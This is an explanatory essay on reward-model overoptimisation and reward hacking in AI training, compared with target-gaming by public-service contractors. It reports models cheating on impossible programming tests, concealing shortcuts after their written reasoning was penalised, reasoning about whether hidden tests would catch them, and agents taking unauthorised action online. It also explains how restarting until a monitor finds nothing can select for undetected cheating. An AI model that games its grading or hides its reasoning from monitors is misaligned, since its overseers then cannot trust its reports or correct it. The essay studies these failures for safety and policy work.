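Finding where quality peaks in a real system requires judging a huge number of responses, and paying people to do this is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model instead. The researchers defined true quality as the scores given by a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used 90,000 of the comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

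They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the responses that the optimised model writes, of

log(probability under the optimised model ÷ probability under the starting model)

If every response is eight times as likely as it was at the start, the KL divergence is log 8, or about 2.1. The distance d is its square root, about 1.4. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

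The gold score, measured from the starting model's average, followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which requires about 1,400 responses.

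| Responses generated | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |

Most of the gain comes from the first hundred responses, and going somewhat past the peak does little harm. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 at a distance of about 4.5 and falls to zero at about 12.2. Distances for the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning moves a model much further to achieve the same improvement.

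Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it with up to 60,000. Its predictions held, which is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the data afterwards.

Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than guessing. They improved with four times as many comparisons, but not with four passes over the same ones. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point worked about as well as stopping the training early. Gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the more capable model didn't exploit the proxy more, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

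### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose true quality has a variance of 4 across responses, the proxy adds independent error with a variance of 1, and both follow a bell curve. A response that scores 5 points above average then has an expected quality 4 points above average, because four fifths of the variance in scores comes from quality. Choosing responses with higher scores therefore improves expected quality by less than the scores suggest, but never lowers it.

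Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may learn to score length highly, and optimisation can then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. A model that judges street cleaning from photographs could fail in the same way if the clean streets in its training examples were usually sunny and contractors learned to take their photographs in sunshine.

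A remedy is to collect fresh comparisons during training and update the reward model. Under the simplifying assumptions that α and β stay the same and distances add up, dividing the training into k rounds raises the final gold score by

β × d × log k

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, one long run to a distance of 8 gives a gold score of 1.35. Four rounds of distance 2, each with a new reward model, would give 5.78. The second figure is probably far too optimistic. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

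Gao and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the experiment, which is that the gold model is correct by definition, whereas people sometimes prefer a response that only looks good. In an earlier OpenAI project, a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. New comparisons from the same people might not have fixed this, just as a second inspector who also judged a drain from the contractor's video would miss the silt.

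### How much optimisation the data can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested whether the curve also applies to methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with OpenAI's GPT-4 judging quality, so removing the separate monitor doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

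Gao and colleagues couldn't find a neat rule for how the amount of data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their theoretical model, the improvement in true quality can be no larger than about

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM))

Here σ is the spread of quality among possible responses, K is the KL divergence the developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimisation gains nothing more from the data and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

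Extra data only slowly raises the largest possible improvement, which depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5 and the largest possible improvement by 12 per cent. A 41 per cent rise would take 100 million comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results.

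However, quality doesn't always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors. The paper also describes an attempt to optimise the prompt of a defect-detection system. One change raised the system's agreement with reference explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying their wording, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

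An experiment on legal questions, *Better Call Reward* (2026), found a decline almost immediately. The table shows three early points in the training.

| Training step | Proxy reward | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% |

By step 45, the KL divergence was only about 0.007, so the model had barely changed by that measure. Over the full 476 steps, accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon, so anyone who judged them by how much they sounded like a lawyer's would have thought they had improved.

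These early accuracy figures come from only 84 questions, so the exact path of accuracy is uncertain. But the experiment shows that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety. A KL limit that works for one reward model may be much too loose for a worse one.

### Models that game their grading

Developers also see gaming, which they usually call reward hacking, in models they intend to release. Programming is a common setting because software can grade a program by running tests on it. A model may find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem.

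One way to measure how often a model cheats is to set it tasks that have no honest solution. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the April 2026 safety document for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible programming problems, and on 20.0 per cent when the prompt told it not to. Anthropic's earlier models cheated more often. These figures don't measure how often the model cheats in ordinary use, where most tasks have an honest solution.

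The trend may have continued. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses specification gaming and cheating, and the company says the model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

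A lower rate of detected cheating may only mean that the remaining cheating is harder to detect, as with the fake lorry trips in Mumbai. OpenAI reports that some models' written reasoning mentions possible hidden tests and whether a forbidden step would be discovered. Evaluators who want to rule out hidden cheating therefore need tests that developers haven't used to choose or train the model.

Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks, known as reward hacking, also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed this up with other models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models learned to cheat reliably, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some cases. Whether the misbehaviour spreads seems to depend on the model and the training.

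### A penalty on the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can read it to find shortcuts that the answer alone wouldn't reveal. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached this reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

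*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's longer report, which adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26 per cent. A developer who relied on the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working well.

If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that number rose by 26 per cent, as the signs of shortcuts did, the number it didn't mention would rise from 112 to 459, while the number it mentioned would fall from 888 to 801. This 10 per cent drop is far smaller than the 61 per cent fall in vocabulary associated with hacking, so the model may also have used fewer such words when it did mention a shortcut. Counting words was a poor way to count shortcuts even when the model mentioned them.

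In a similar run where the penalty didn't reach the reasoning, the amount of such discussion stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. But these were small runs unconnected to any released model, and the percentages may be quite different in a large run. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Anthropic made a similar mistake, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The written reasoning was exposed to the reward in 8 per cent of the training environments, the sets of tasks in which a model practises. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that auditing 100 random samples of what the grader received would probably have caught this. If each sample had an 8 per cent chance of showing the error, the chance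 of missing it every time would be

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

Serco's auditors in Cornwall, by contrast, were unlikely to find an altered case by checking 80, because staff had altered only about one in 400. A large sample helps only if the person checking knows what the error looks like, and Redwood Research sets the same condition.

### What contractors and trained models have in common

Contractors and trained models are both judged by a score that stands in for something harder to measure. As in the multitask model, they put their effort into what the score measures. The evidence on public services also matches the early part of the overoptimisation curve, where real improvement and gaming occur together. The closest parallel is New Zealand, where emergency departments made their real gains in the first 18 months and gamed the target more heavily later.

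Evidence for the later part of the curve is harder to find. Targets badly harmed some patients, such as those who lost their sight while waiting for follow-up appointments. But none of the studies of hospitals, ambulances or schools traced a whole service that improved under a target and then became worse than before. They weren't designed to look for this, and few measured true quality at several levels of pressure. An authority therefore shouldn't assume that a contractor will follow Gao and colleagues' curve, let alone use their formula to set deductions.

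The comparison is stronger when detection leads to a penalty. In Google's run, the penalty applied to mentions of shortcuts, which became rarer while signs of shortcuts increased. Operators that report their own failures, as at Medway and under most PFI contracts, are likewise penalized for what they record. In both cases, the penalty can reduce the number of recorded problems without improving conduct.

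Gaming can also spread through a company without anyone planning it, much as it does in best-of-n sampling. Suppose a cleaning firm promotes the site managers with the highest scores. Most earn their scores through good work, but a few photograph only the cleanest rooms. If the firm never checks how managers got their scores, it will promote too many of the ones who gamed them, and new managers will copy their methods. The directors may believe they are rewarding cleanliness.

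But intention still matters for contractors. The Serco employees who altered records knew which patients had waited too long, and a manager can read a new contract and plan how to exploit it before the first inspection. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied in 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. Models that reason in writing about hidden tests resemble the manager more than the three-response example, whether or not we call this intention.

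### Attempts, norms and penalties

A contractor usually gets far fewer chances than an AI system in training to learn what passes. Monthly reports over a 25-year contract produce 300 scores, while the experiment on legal questions used about 15,000. If a trick turns up by accident once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of finding it is 3 per cent in 300 attempts and 78 per cent in 15,000.

Automated monitoring narrows this difference. Mumbai's system checked roughly 48,000 lorry trips in 2025, or about 1,900 for each of the 25 companies. Drivers don't vary every trip to see what happens, and a real lorryload of silt costs far more than a paragraph of text. But a contractor that can upload a photograph, see its score and upload another has something close to best-of-n sampling. If it can use an AI tool to write its daily reports, extra attempts at those also cost almost nothing.

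Professional norms restrain some people from gaming a measure even when they would benefit from it. The New Zealand hospital staff who resisted pressure to falsify departure times are an example. A language model can also learn to follow norms, and telling Claude Mythos Preview not to cheat nearly halved its rate of cheating. But a nurse learns norms from training and colleagues outside the hospital's scoring system, while the process that rewards a model for a high score can also weaken its tendency to follow norms.

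Legal liability has no direct equivalent inside a training run. A company can lose money, contracts and its reputation, and its managers can go to prison for fraud, but none of these penalties apply to a model. A court might hold the developer responsible for harm, which would affect the model only if the developer trained it differently.

Rare checks with severe penalties may work on contractors but do little in training AI models. A contractor that has read its contract may be deterred by a heavy fine it has never paid, whereas reinforcement learning changes a model only through the scores it receives. If developers check one response in 100,000 and the training run contains 15,000, there is an 86 per cent chance that they check none, in which case the size of the penalty is irrelevant. A model can still respond to a written warning, as the result for impossible programming problems suggests,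 but the warning then works as an instruction and not as a fine.

AI training also lacks whistleblowers. In Cornwall, staff exposed altered records that an audit had missed, but no colleague with separate interests watches a model during training. The nearest substitute is the model's own written reasoning, which Google's penalty made less informative. Serco's search of employees' lockers could have had a similar effect, since people who expect punishment for speaking up tend to keep quiet.

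### Inspecting and restarting the optimiser

The developer has much more power over a model than an authority has over a contractor. It can record every response, give copies of the model the same task under different conditions, and return to a version saved before the gaming began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes returning to an earlier version after reward hacking. Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning after AI agents took unauthorised action on the internet.

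An authority can't do the same with a hospital operator. It may spend years in court before it can end a contract, and patients need a clean hospital in the meantime. When Mumbai blacklisted contractors, two of the city's administrative wards had no one to clean their drains. A company also keeps what it has learned about the monitor when it signs a new contract, whereas an earlier version of a model lacks the tricks the model learned later.

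Restarting has limits, though, because it is also a form of selection. Suppose half of all training runs produce an honest model, 40 per cent produce one whose cheating the monitor detects and 10 per cent produce one whose cheating it misses. A developer who restarts until the monitor finds nothing will get an honest model five times out of six, rather than one time in two. But the chance of getting a model whose cheating the monitor misses also rises, from one in ten to one in six, and testing again with the same monitor won't reveal the cheating. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls this kind of problem "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

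Developers also have a conflict of interest. They own the monitor, but they also sell the model, and a restart uses up their time and computing power. Outsiders who depend on a developer's reports are in much the same position as a hospital trust that depends on its operator's figures.

### A prediction about contractors

If the number of low-effort attempts explains much of the difference between contractors and trained models, gaming should grow fastest where contractors can try repeatedly and see the result at once. It should grow more slowly where each attempt requires physical work or feedback comes only monthly. A learned monitor that scores photographs would then be riskier if it returned each score immediately than if it reported only a monthly total.

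Several authorities could jointly test this on 40 cleaning contracts held by different operators. In 20 contracts, chosen at random, cleaners would see each photograph's score immediately and could replace the photograph. In the other 20, the operator would receive only a monthly average and an explanation of what the authority considers clean. Independent inspectors would back-check both groups.

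Suppose that after a year the monitor rates 90 per cent of rooms clean in the first group and 85 per cent in the second, while the inspectors find 70 and 80 per cent. The immediate scores would have widened the gap between the monitor and the inspectors from 5 points to 20 and led to dirtier rooms. If the inspectors instead found 88 and 80 per cent, the feedback would have helped cleaners do better work, and the comparison with reinforcement learning would have been misleading. Both outcomes are possible, because a cleaner who sees a low score can respond by mopping the floor or by moving the camera.
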